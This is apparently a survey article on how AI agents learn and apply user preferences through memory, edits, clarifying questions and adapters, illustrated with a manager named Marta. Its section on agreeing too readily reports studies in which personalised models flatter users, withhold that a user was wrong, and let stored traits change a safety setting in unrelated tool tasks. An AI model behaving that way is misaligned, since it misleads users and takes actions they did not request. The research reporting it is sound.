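Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One loan application in the test addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard". The models seem to have treated each stored preference as an instruction. In the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared, reasoning before answering made the models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

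The contrast with PrefEval may come partly from where the preference appears. A remark in the middle of a conversation is easy to overlook, while an entry in a list of the user's preferences looks like an order. The instruction to be selective helped a great deal and reduced the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. Marta's firm could add a similar line to its agent's instructions. But Yoon and colleagues kept only cases where the right choice was clear, and it is easier to see that a loan application shouldn't contain jokes than to decide how long a contract review should be.

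### Four months with four simulated users

In BenchPreS the model is given the user's preferences, but in MemPABench (Li, Chen and colleagues, *Why Bother Me Again?*, 2026) the agent has to learn them from how the user reacts to its work. MemPABench covers 14 interaction preferences, meaning how a person wants an agent to help rather than what they like to eat or watch. They include the length of replies, how much reasoning the agent shows, whether it acts without asking, and whether it contacts the user unprompted. Each has a few possible settings, and a user may want, for example, terse replies at work but detailed ones in personal life.

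Li and colleagues based their four users on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and took most of the settings from the scripts. They changed the names and places so that a model could not rely on what it knew about the characters. A model given the disguised profile guessed 46.4% of the settings correctly, close to the 45.2% expected from random guessing. A model that knew who the character was guessed 53.2% correctly.

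Each user goes through 99 sessions, which cover four simulated months. In 94 of them, the agent uses tools to do a task, such as sending a message or changing a calendar, while a language model plays the user and reacts to how the agent does it. The user may object to a reminder nobody asked for, but never names the setting. In the other five, something the agent does has an unwelcome result, and the user changes one preference. For example, a user whose agent sent a message too early might now want to approve messages first.

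The agent then gets new tasks, each forcing a choice about one preference. It can't see the old conversations, only its memory. Before acting, it must name the setting it has chosen, so Li and colleagues can tell a wrong choice from a right choice carried out badly.

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of memory. With file memory, a model condenses older conversations into one file, which the agent reads in full. Simple retrieval searches the raw messages, while Mem0 and a similar system, MemOS, extract information from the messages and search that. They ran each with GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also tested the models with no memory and with the correct setting supplied. The table gives averages over the four models. The second column of scores covers only preferences that differ between work and personal life, and the third only those that changed.

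| Memory | Correct choice | Correct both at work and in personal life | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After four months of experience, agents that searched their memories chose no better than agents with no memory. Li and colleagues found that this was mainly because the model rarely had a relevant preference in its context just before it chose. With the three search-based systems, a preference that applied to the choice was present in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory.

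In one such case, a user had objected when the agent sent an unprompted reminder about work, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar choice came up, simple retrieval found the old reminder but not the objection to it, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other past events. The agents using these three systems wrongly decided to contact the user often, while the agent with the file read the objection and chose correctly.

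The systems searched for text similar to the user's latest message, so they probably failed for the same reason Mem0 missed implied changes on STALE. A request to arrange a meeting doesn't look much like a complaint about reminders. Mem0 did well in the database job, where a question about prices resembles a stored fact about prices. A separate search for how the user likes to be helped might have found the complaint, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

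File memory loads these preferences every time because an agent needs them in nearly every session, but the agent can then apply a rule in the wrong setting. One user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and the file listed this as a general rule. After the user later corrected the agent at work, the file contained only a narrow exception. The user wanted the agent to organise several topics together at work, but with three of the four models it kept to one at a time in every attempt. Across all the preferences that differed between the two settings, agents with file memory applied the one from the wrong setting 26.9% of the time.

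File memory scored 14.4%, compared with 21.8% for no memory. Only 18 preferences differed between work and personal life, so the gap is little more than one preference. The result is better evidence that the file failed to help with context than that it did harm.

When Li and colleagues supplied the correct setting, the models nearly always chose it, but they often failed to act on five of the settings, including terse replies, hidden reasoning and offering few options. Among replies where the model had chosen correctly, only 60% followed these five settings well, compared with 95% for the other 25. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day", with three reasons. Marta's agent could therefore store her remark, find it, judge correctly that it applies to her question about the sofas, and still send her a twelve-line reply.

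### Preferences scattered through orders and reviews

Preferences about content raise a further difficulty, because people often reveal them through what they do. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent uses 66 tools to order deliveries, choose local services and book travel. It learns about each user from scraps of conversation and from records of searches, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant or misleading. Some preferences appear, change or stop applying between tasks.

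The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded about 50% of the time with the whole history in its context, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of the tasks. Its average success rate fell to 45% when it relied on its own notes and to 43% when it searched the records. The six highest-scoring configurations all did worse with notes than with the full history, while two thirds of the other 21 did slightly better with notes. Apparently, strong models can find things in the full history that their notes leave out, while weaker models benefit from having less to read.

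Chen and colleagues then gave the models the correct preferences. DeepSeek's models averaged 52.7, compared with 44.1 when they had to infer the preferences, and Claude models averaged 51.2, compared with 46.0. These differences are approximate, because the two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks. Even with the correct preferences, the agents failed in nearly half their attempts.

In MemPABench, giving agents the preference nearly solved the problem of choosing. The difference is probably that those agents received the exact setting for a single choice, while agents in VitaBench 2.0 have to weigh several preferences against each other as they look through products and prices. In many failures, the agent picked something popular or highly rated instead of something that suited the user. Some failures came from mistakes with the tools, which knowing the user better would not prevent.

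The agents did worst when they needed more information before acting. For example, a user might want spicy food only when eating with friends, so the agent has to ask who is coming. On these tasks, Claude models averaged 27.4 and DeepSeek's averaged 27.8. The agents often went ahead without asking for the missing information.

Some requests draw on several areas of a person's life, as when planning a family trip involves what someone has said about flights, food and money over many months. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests with ten simulated users whose preferences build up across about 20 areas. With various memory systems, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave a satisfactory first answer 46–55% of the time when a request concerned one area, but only 20–33% when it concerned several. An agent with an independent 50% chance of getting each of two areas right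 would get both right 25% of the time, so a fall of this size need not mean that combining preferences is especially hard.

### Whether simulated users are too consistent

One objection to all these tests is that the simulated users have precise, consistent preferences. In MemPABench, a preference stays fixed until a planned event changes it, and two people who checked a sample of the simulated users' reactions found that 99.3% conveyed the intended preference. A real user may welcome a one-line answer on Monday and complain on Tuesday that a similar one lacks detail, for no consistent reason. If real users are like this, agents would do worse with them than with simulated users, and some choices would have no correct answer to learn.

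In other ways, a real user would be easier. Li and colleagues stopped their simulated users from naming a setting, but Marta can write, "Ask me before you email a supplier." She can also answer a question, or ask for a shorter version of a message and get it seconds later. The scores are therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent would satisfy a real manager. The explanation for the failed searches is more reliable. The user's objection was in the store but the search didn't return it, which could happen just as easily with a real user.

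In PERMA, Liu and colleagues added vague requests, sudden changes of subject and contradictory remarks to their simulated users' conversations. For the ten models that read the whole history, accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by less than two percentage points. But a language model wrote the added confusion, and each user still had a settled preference. The experiment shows that models can cope with untidy wording, but it doesn't test how they handle a person who hasn't decided what they want. Testing that would require real people who work with an agent for months and judge its choices as they go.

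### When the agent agrees too readily

Knowing a user well can also make an agent less honest with them. Suppose Marta introduced her firm's new returns policy, and the agent's notes say she is proud of it. When she asks why refunds have risen, the agent may blame the season rather than her policy. Training made OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattering, but a note could have a similar effect without changing the model's weights.

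In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) personalised five models using conversations from real people, 38 students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. Each model gave advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted how often each model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

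Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 30% of the time when it had no information about the user. Adding a short profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points. The rate rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 36%, and by 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 73%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

It is less clear that knowledge of the user made the models more agreeable. The full conversations contained everything in the profiles, but they raised the figures for the first three models by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Where Jain and colleagues could check how well a model understood a student's personality, this understanding made no significant difference to how often the model agreed. Even long conversations unrelated to the student made Gemini 9 points more agreeable. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest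 that this instruction may have mattered more than what the model knew. If so, a firm could reduce the problem by changing a few sentences of its instructions. On politics, however, the students found that explanations matched their own views more closely when the model had guessed those views correctly.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was about 97% on questions where a stored belief could lead to undue agreement, and 53% on questions where a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life could intrude. These figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that would provoke them, and counted a model as failing a question if at least one of three answers was bad. Under this rule, a model that went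 wrong 60% of the time on each attempt would fail about 94% of the questions, if the attempts were independent. Undue agreement fell substantially when memory was switched off, which is a more informative comparison.

When an agent has tools, a stored trait can affect its actions as well as its answers. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where, for example, a note about everyday impatience could change a safety setting in an unrelated task. Such failures rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it, and failures involving undue agreement doubled. Although the paper used cases designed to expose these problems and proposed a filter to prevent them, the rise is large, and a wrong action may be harder to undo than a flattering reply.

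Withholding too many memories can make a model less helpful. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that closely resembled the question, undue agreement fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Instructing the models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts gave a better balance. For Marta's agent, this would mean recording her pride in the returns policy as her opinion and checking the refund data separately. Leaving her pride out of the notes would be safer, but the agent may need to know about it when deciding how to give her the bad news.

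## Learning a writer's preferences from edits and questions

When Marta receives a two-page report and wants one page, she will probably cut it herself and send it on without telling the agent why. The agent can compare her version with its own to work out what she prefers. It could also have asked her how long the report should be before writing it. Her edits are no extra work, since she would make them anyway, but they are hard to interpret. A question gets a more direct answer but takes up her time. Methods that learn from edits have worked well with simulated users and much less well with real people. Questions have worked better with people, although agents are poor at choosing what to ask.

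### From an edit to a written preference

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies learning from edits as a repeated exchange called PRELUDE. In each round, the agent writes a summary or an email from a document, and the user edits the draft until it suits them. The agent's penalty is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the user's version. For example, a draft that needs 40 deletions and 10 replacements has a penalty of 50.

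Developers can use edits to update a model's weights, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) does. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, leaves the weights alone and stores a description of each preference in words:

1. The agent finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one, up to five of them.
2. The model merges the preferences stored with those documents into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points".
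3. It writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the user changed a lot, the model infers a preference that would explain the edits. If the user changed little or nothing, the agent keeps the description it used.
6. The agent stores the result with the new document for later rounds.

Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of each task, with GPT-4 as both the agent and the simulated user. The user's preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, summaries of encyclopedia pages had to be brief bullet points, while summaries of news had to read like stories for young children. The agent had to work out which documents were of the same kind. The table gives the total number of edited tokens for the best version of each method.

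| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. These reductions were 37% and 78%, respectively, of what an agent that knew the true preferences would have achieved. Applying one preference to every summary was worse than learning nothing, just as it would be if Marta's agent applied "keep it short" to contracts. CIPHER's failures on summaries usually came from a wrong inference in step 5, where the model often missed that the user wanted something brief.

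Three people also edited a mix of 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and 77% of those written with the true preference. But Gao and colleagues had told them which style to prefer, so this doesn't show that CIPHER could learn a person's own taste.

### How much one edit proves

Suppose the agent starts with no idea whether Marta wants short or long reports, so each has a probability of 0.5. If she wants short ones, the chance that she shortens a given draft is 0.8. If she wants long ones, the chance is still 0.3, because she may cut a paragraph that is wrong or a table that the directors have already seen. When she shortens a draft, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she wants short reports:

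(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

After a second shortening edit it is

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 88%

This calculation treats the two edits as separate evidence, but the second adds very little if Marta cut the same unwanted table both times. It also considers only two of the many possible explanations for an edit. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of how coding agents learn from corrections, found that a simulated user was better at noticing a problem than at identifying which preference it violated. The simulated user objected in 95% of the cases where five real researchers had, but its objection expressed the right preference only 67% of the time.

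One precaution is to record less. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for planning and sending emails, has the model note what the user changed and at what stage of the work, without guessing why. When learning from edited emails, it ignores changes to content, such as a corrected date. A note that Marta removed the Porto table in March would be accurate but wouldn't help the agent decide what to do in April.

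Another precaution is to test the guess. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, had the model write a new draft from its inferred description, compare the draft with the user's text, and revise the description until the two matched or it ran out of attempts. The model then split the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and dropped any that the user's earlier texts did not support. This method, PROSE, improved on CIPHER by 33% with a simulated user. The description added little when the model could also read the user's texts directly, improving results by at most 9% over the texts alone.

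Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the simulated user write each text from scratch, because they found that a draft influences what the user writes. Marta wants an agent so that she doesn't have to write the report, but the reports she wrote before she had the agent could serve as its first examples.

### What people do with a draft

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. They compared an agent that learned nothing with two that learned from the user's edits. One read the last five drafts alongside their edited versions, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With the simulated user, both learning agents beat the non-learning agent after a single edit, then stopped improving.

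With 30 people who each edited ten summaries, the agent that read past edits did not measurably improve. The agent with the list did improve measurably, but only eight people used it, and they seem to have just deleted sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped.

The human users and the GPT-4o users edited very differently. When the summary was for children, people's versions averaged 88 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 157. GPT-4o rewrote whole texts in an exaggerated style, which made its preferences easy to infer. In one case, the agent correctly noted that a person had "shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

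The study was small, and participants were told not to spend too long on each summary. A newer model than GPT-4o might infer more from the same edits, but it would have the same trouble with people who don't edit. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who made no changes to the first summary, assuming that they were not taking the task seriously, but Marta's agent has to deal with weeks when she is too busy to edit.

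People also accept sentences they would not have written themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits moved the drafts towards each person's style, which a program had measured from texts they wrote without help. The edited texts were still closer to the AI's style, yet people felt these texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited AI paragraphs about their opinions much less than the researchers had expected.

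An agent that learned from such edits would conclude that people like most of its style. That may be right if the aim is to save them editing, since they were satisfied, but the edits leave out most of what the agent would need to write as they would.

### Asking before writing

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, a method they named generative active task elicitation (GATE). Before each question, GPT-4 received the conversation so far and an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most without repeating what had already been covered. It chose questions by its own judgement, without calculating how informative each would be.

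The experiment used three kinds of question. For a person choosing articles to read, an open question might be about their hobbies, and a yes-or-no question might be whether they enjoy reading about health. For the third kind, GPT-4 made up an article title and short description and asked whether the person would read the article.

Each of the 388 participants told the model one of three things: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered questions for five minutes, while others had up to five minutes to write a description of their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

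Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the difference in the task about stealing bread could be chance. The other two kinds of question led to better predictions in only some tasks. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. GPT-4 is an old model, and judging email addresses is much simpler than doing a job. But the people in this study answered for themselves, which is still unusual in personalisation research.

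### When a question is worth a minute

Li and colleagues' interviews ran for a fixed time. An agent at work has to decide whether to ask at all, and a simple rule is to ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of the question

Suppose a report of the wrong length costs Marta 20 minutes, and answering a question about length costs her one. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. With the probabilities from before, the rule works out as follows:

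| Shortening edits so far | Chance that she wants short reports | Expected cost of writing a short one without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 minutes | Yes |
| 1 | 73% | 5.5 minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 88% | 2.5 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 95% | 1.0 minute | Makes no difference |
| 4 | 98% | 0.4 minutes | No |

So asking is still worthwhile after two edits, when a person might already feel sure. The table includes the time lost on only one report. If a wrong guess would spoil three reports before anyone noticed, the expected loss after four edits would be 1.2 minutes, and the agent should still ask. Questions about lasting preferences are therefore worth more than questions about a single task.

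*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule. The agent lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. It then goes through the possible answers to a question and estimates how much, on average, an answer would improve its choice of action. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks ranging from guessing animals to choosing flights, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

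Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to learn a preference is to let the user correct a draft. If Marta always checks the report and can fix its length in two minutes, the expected correction time after two edits is only 0.25 minutes, so the agent should write it without asking. If the report goes straight to the directors, the agent should ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking first with letting the user make corrections. In a test with simulated users, REVOIR asked less when they could correct its answers afterwards, while the other methods asked more.

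In simulated cooking tasks, where users had preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to a request it might have misunderstood.

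### What agents fail to ask

An agent can rely on waiting for corrections only if they explain what was wrong. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people work with an agent that planned things like delivery routes, and the people knew facts missing from the agent's records. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the missing fact. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time, so simulations can make learning from corrections look much easier than it is.

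Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic simulated user and tested newer models on 43 planning tasks. Each task had hidden facts that changed the best plan, and most tasks also had similar hidden facts that did not. For example, it might matter that one van has to be back by 10:00, but not that another has to be back by 10:40. A good agent would work out which van's return time could affect its plan and ask about that one.

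GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models, planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for them, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the unimportant ones, so they chose what to ask only slightly better than at random. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts.

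The test is stricter than most offices would be, because the simulated user would not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?" Marta would answer such a question, but she might not think of the late tickets in Porto unless the agent asked about Sunday's figures.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models asked too few questions, especially in long conversations, and made up missing details. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions but does little to teach them when they need to ask one.

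Developers have begun to train agents directly on how to ask questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward to teach a model when to ask and another to teach it which questions elicit the missing fact. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) rewards an agent for completing the task, demanding little effort from the user, and following the user's wishes about how it asks. The trained agent improved on all three.

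*IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question the user before it writes a research report, and the agent performed best with a limit of nine rounds of questions. The simulated user had unlimited patience, but Marta would not answer that many questions every Monday.

An AI coworker also has to ask about a user's preferences before it needs them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) proposes a test in which the user is present only in the early sessions, and the agent later has to apply the user's lasting rules alone. If Marta is on holiday when the refund figures look strange, the agent can follow her wishes only if it asked about such cases before she left.

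### Preferences that people cannot state

Even a well-chosen question depends on the person knowing the answer. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". In that task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information about the person.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people compared situations in which they might want an AI to draft something for them. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no measurable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. A system built on their stated reasons predicted 57.7% of choices, and one built on their behaviour predicted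 61.3%. The difference is small, and neither system predicts well enough to be much use to Marta.

A question that would otherwise be worth asking may not be if the user's answers are unreliable. After two edits, Marta's agent has a 12.3% chance of being wrong about length. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, because she imagines wanting more detail than she actually reads. If the agent follows her answer, its chance of error falls by only 2.3 percentage points, to 10%. That saves her 28 seconds on average, but the question takes a minute of her time. For preferences that people describe badly, an agent may do better to write a draft and see how the user edits it.

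The agent can also ask about examples. In the email-address task, questions clearly improved predictions only when GPT-4 showed people an invented address and asked whether they would accept it. Marta may not be able to say how worrying a bad number should sound, but she could choose between a calm and an alarmed opening for the same report.

The writer might have no preference until she sees the two versions, and then her choice would depend partly on what the agent had written. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of effect and found none, as people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as others did. But the cases were short and had yes-or-no answers, which leaves less room for influence than a full draft does.

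Few studies last long enough to show how quickly people tire of questions. *PersonaMail* (2026) tested an email assistant that asks detailed questions about how to address a recipient and stores the answers. People took about as long to write their first email with it as with Google's Gemini. When they could reuse stored preferences, they averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds per email, compared with 15 minutes 24 seconds with Gemini.

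One participant answered the questions carefully the first time, only checked the answers quickly the second time, and by the third was more willing to trust the system. An assistant should save time this way, but quicker checks also make a change of preference easier to miss. If new directors want a two-page report, Marta may still approve "one page" out of habit.

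## Training a model on one workplace or one user

Notes, corrections and answers to questions reach an agent as text, which it has to find and read again for each task. A firm could instead train a model on its workplace, so that some of the learning stays in the weights. Engram, a start-up that trains models on its customers' information, combined the two approaches in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). It gave a model a fixed set of notes about a workplace and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use them.

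### Practice at using notes

The experiment covered three workplaces, two of them invented:

| Workplace | What the agent could search | Example of a task | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented law firm | About 100 million tokens of emails, memos, legal documents and spreadsheets | Find the antitrust cases that regulators cleared, with the documents | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| An invented office-supplies business | A data warehouse with inconsistent names and definitions | Decide whether to approve more spending on advertising | GLM-5.3-Flash |
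| Engram itself | The company's internal pages as of October 2026 | Trace how a team's goals changed over its daily meetings | Qwen 3.8 27B |

Claude models had written the notes, and the agent in training only read them. In each practice task, it could open notes and original files in any order before answering. The reward rose with accuracy and fell with cost, roughly as

reward = accuracy − λ × cost

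A larger λ makes the agent cheaper to run but possibly less accurate. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts that score above the average for the same task. Engram then tested the agent on tasks it had not practised.

Training raised the models' accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points when they used the same notes before and after. The trained models also beat frontier models (the strongest general models available) that had the same notes.

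The agents probably learned, among other things, when to keep searching. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had earlier tried GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the invented law firm, and they met only about half of the grading criteria. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) reports that both models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found, but failed to keep looking when they needed to. A written rule such as "search thoroughly" is too vague to fix this, but reinforcement learning can, because an attempt that stops too early scores worse than one that continues.

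Engram reported these results for its own method. It also helped Harvey build the simulated law firm, and the third workplace is Engram's own. The law firm's builders wrote a short specification of each case before generating the documents, so they knew the right answers. A real firm would have to write and grade its own practice tasks, which could cost more than the training.

Training cost 5–30% as much as building the notes. If the notes cost $20,000, training would add $1,000 to $6,000. Engram reports that this pays for itself within days, because its trained models cost less per question than frontier models of similar accuracy. But how soon it pays for itself depends on how many questions people ask. If training cost $3,000 and saved 30 cents a question, it would take 10,000 questions to recover the cost, or almost two centuries if the model were used only for Marta's weekly report.

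Engram also edited the notes without retraining the model. After 23 million tokens of edits, the trained model still did better than the untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies for using notes rather than just memorising their contents. If so, much of the gain has little to do with the particular workplace. A model that has practised at one firm should also do better at the next, and an AI company could include that practice when training its general model. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes the more ambitious aim of Engram's founders, which is to put a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years does. In this experiment, though, most of the knowledge seems to have stayed in the notes.

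Training can also improve how a model writes notes. Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, rewarded each rewrite of a memory only for how much it improved current and later results over the previous memory. When the task was extracting information from documents, results improved while the memory became nearly 80% shorter. The trained note-writer was also useful in other subject areas and to other models, without further training.

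### How an adapter changes a model

Engram trained adapters and left the original weights alone. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and the usual kind of adapter adds a correction to a matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Training it directly means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. With the adapter, training instead adjusts two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), which together have 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W. The shared dimension, 8, is called the rank.

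When this part of the model receives an input x, a list of 4,096 numbers, it computes

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a correction to the usual output. Loosely, A picks out eight features of the input and B determines how the model responds to each. One feature might be active when the text is a weekly report and shift the output towards shorter sentences, although adapters rarely learn features this clear-cut. The low rank limits how complicated the correction can be, which saves space and makes it harder for the adapter to memorise a few examples.

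*PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with other ways of imitating individual writers. It used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and public collections of past writing by many users. The score, out of 100, measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

| Writing task | Untrained model | Model with the user's similar past texts | One adapter for all users | One adapter per user |
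|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of papers | 35.0 | 35.1 | 34.9 | 41.5 |
| Product reviews | 34.0 | 33.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Posts on a topic | 28.9 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 31.9 |
| News headlines | 13.1 | 14.7 | 21.9 | 23.8 |
| Titles of papers | 39.1 | 39.8 | 46.5 | 51.5 |

Personal adapters did much better than retrieving past texts, but the comparison favours them because retrieval seems to have been tested on the untrained model. The personal adapters were added to an adapter trained on everyone's data, so their scores also reflect training on the task itself. For headlines, the shared adapter alone accounts for 8.8 of the 10.7 points gained. For abstracts, the whole gain came from the personal adapters. Word overlap with the user's text is also a crude measure, since a headline can use different words and still suit the writer.

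A separate adapter for every user takes up a lot of storage, and it can overfit, which means learning accidents of a few examples as if they were rules. PLUME reduces both problems by keeping the shared A and B fixed and training a small matrix C between them for each user, along with a few small corrections:

W′ = W + BCA

At rank 8, C has only 64 numbers. The shared matrices represent ways users' writing can vary, and C mixes them for one person. This reduced the numbers stored per user by more than 95%, with similar scores on most tasks. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) replaces separate training for each user with a second network that produces an adapter directly from the user's profile, though its tests covered only one task per user.

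An adapter trained on one person's data can learn much that isn't specific to that person. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used the Google search histories of 150 people to collect web pages they had visited, then trained one adapter per person for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each adapter made its own person's unseen pages easier to predict. About 70% of that improvement also appeared on other people's pages, and the rest was specific to the individual.

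The participants had also answered 36 general-knowledge questions, and Wigbels and colleagues tested whether each person's adapter made the model answer as that person had. After they corrected for the model's preference for common phrases, the adapters did not make its answers match people's more often. When a person had chosen a wrong answer, the adapter made the model less likely to choose it. The model had become better informed in general. Retrieving passages from the person's pages did not improve the match either. A larger model might do better, but visited pages are a poor record of what someone believes, just as Marta's inbox is a poor record of what she thinks matters.

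### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. It happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, both equal to 1, and it multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. Given inputs of 1 and 1, it answers 2. The model is then trained to answer 3 for inputs of 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises that weight from 1 to 3. Inputs of 1 and 1 now give 4 instead of the correct 2.

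Nothing in the new example showed that the old answer was at risk. Training on both examples would have produced weights of 3 and −1, which get both right. That is why rehearsal helped so much in *In-Cell Learning*. But a firm that adapts another company's model usually doesn't have the model's original training data, so it can rehearse only its own material or some general substitute.

An adapter leaves W unchanged, so removing it restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is attached, the correction BA applies to every input, including those unrelated to the new material, so the model can still forget.

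### Self-distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce someone else's text token by token. If an expert phrases an answer in a way the model never would, training changes the weights to make that phrasing likely, even if the phrasing has nothing to do with why the answer is correct. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model learn from its own answers instead.

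The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a task and a worked example of how to do it, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and the training compares how likely each of them finds every possible next token. Suppose the task is Marta's report and the student has written "This week's". It gives "sales" a probability of 0.6 and "complaints" 0.2. The teacher has one of her finished reports in its context and gives them 0.1 and 0.8, so the training moves the student towards "complaints". Where the two already agree, the weights barely change. In its basic form, the training minimises the average, over the student's answers, of

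log [P(answer | task) / P(answer | task, example)]

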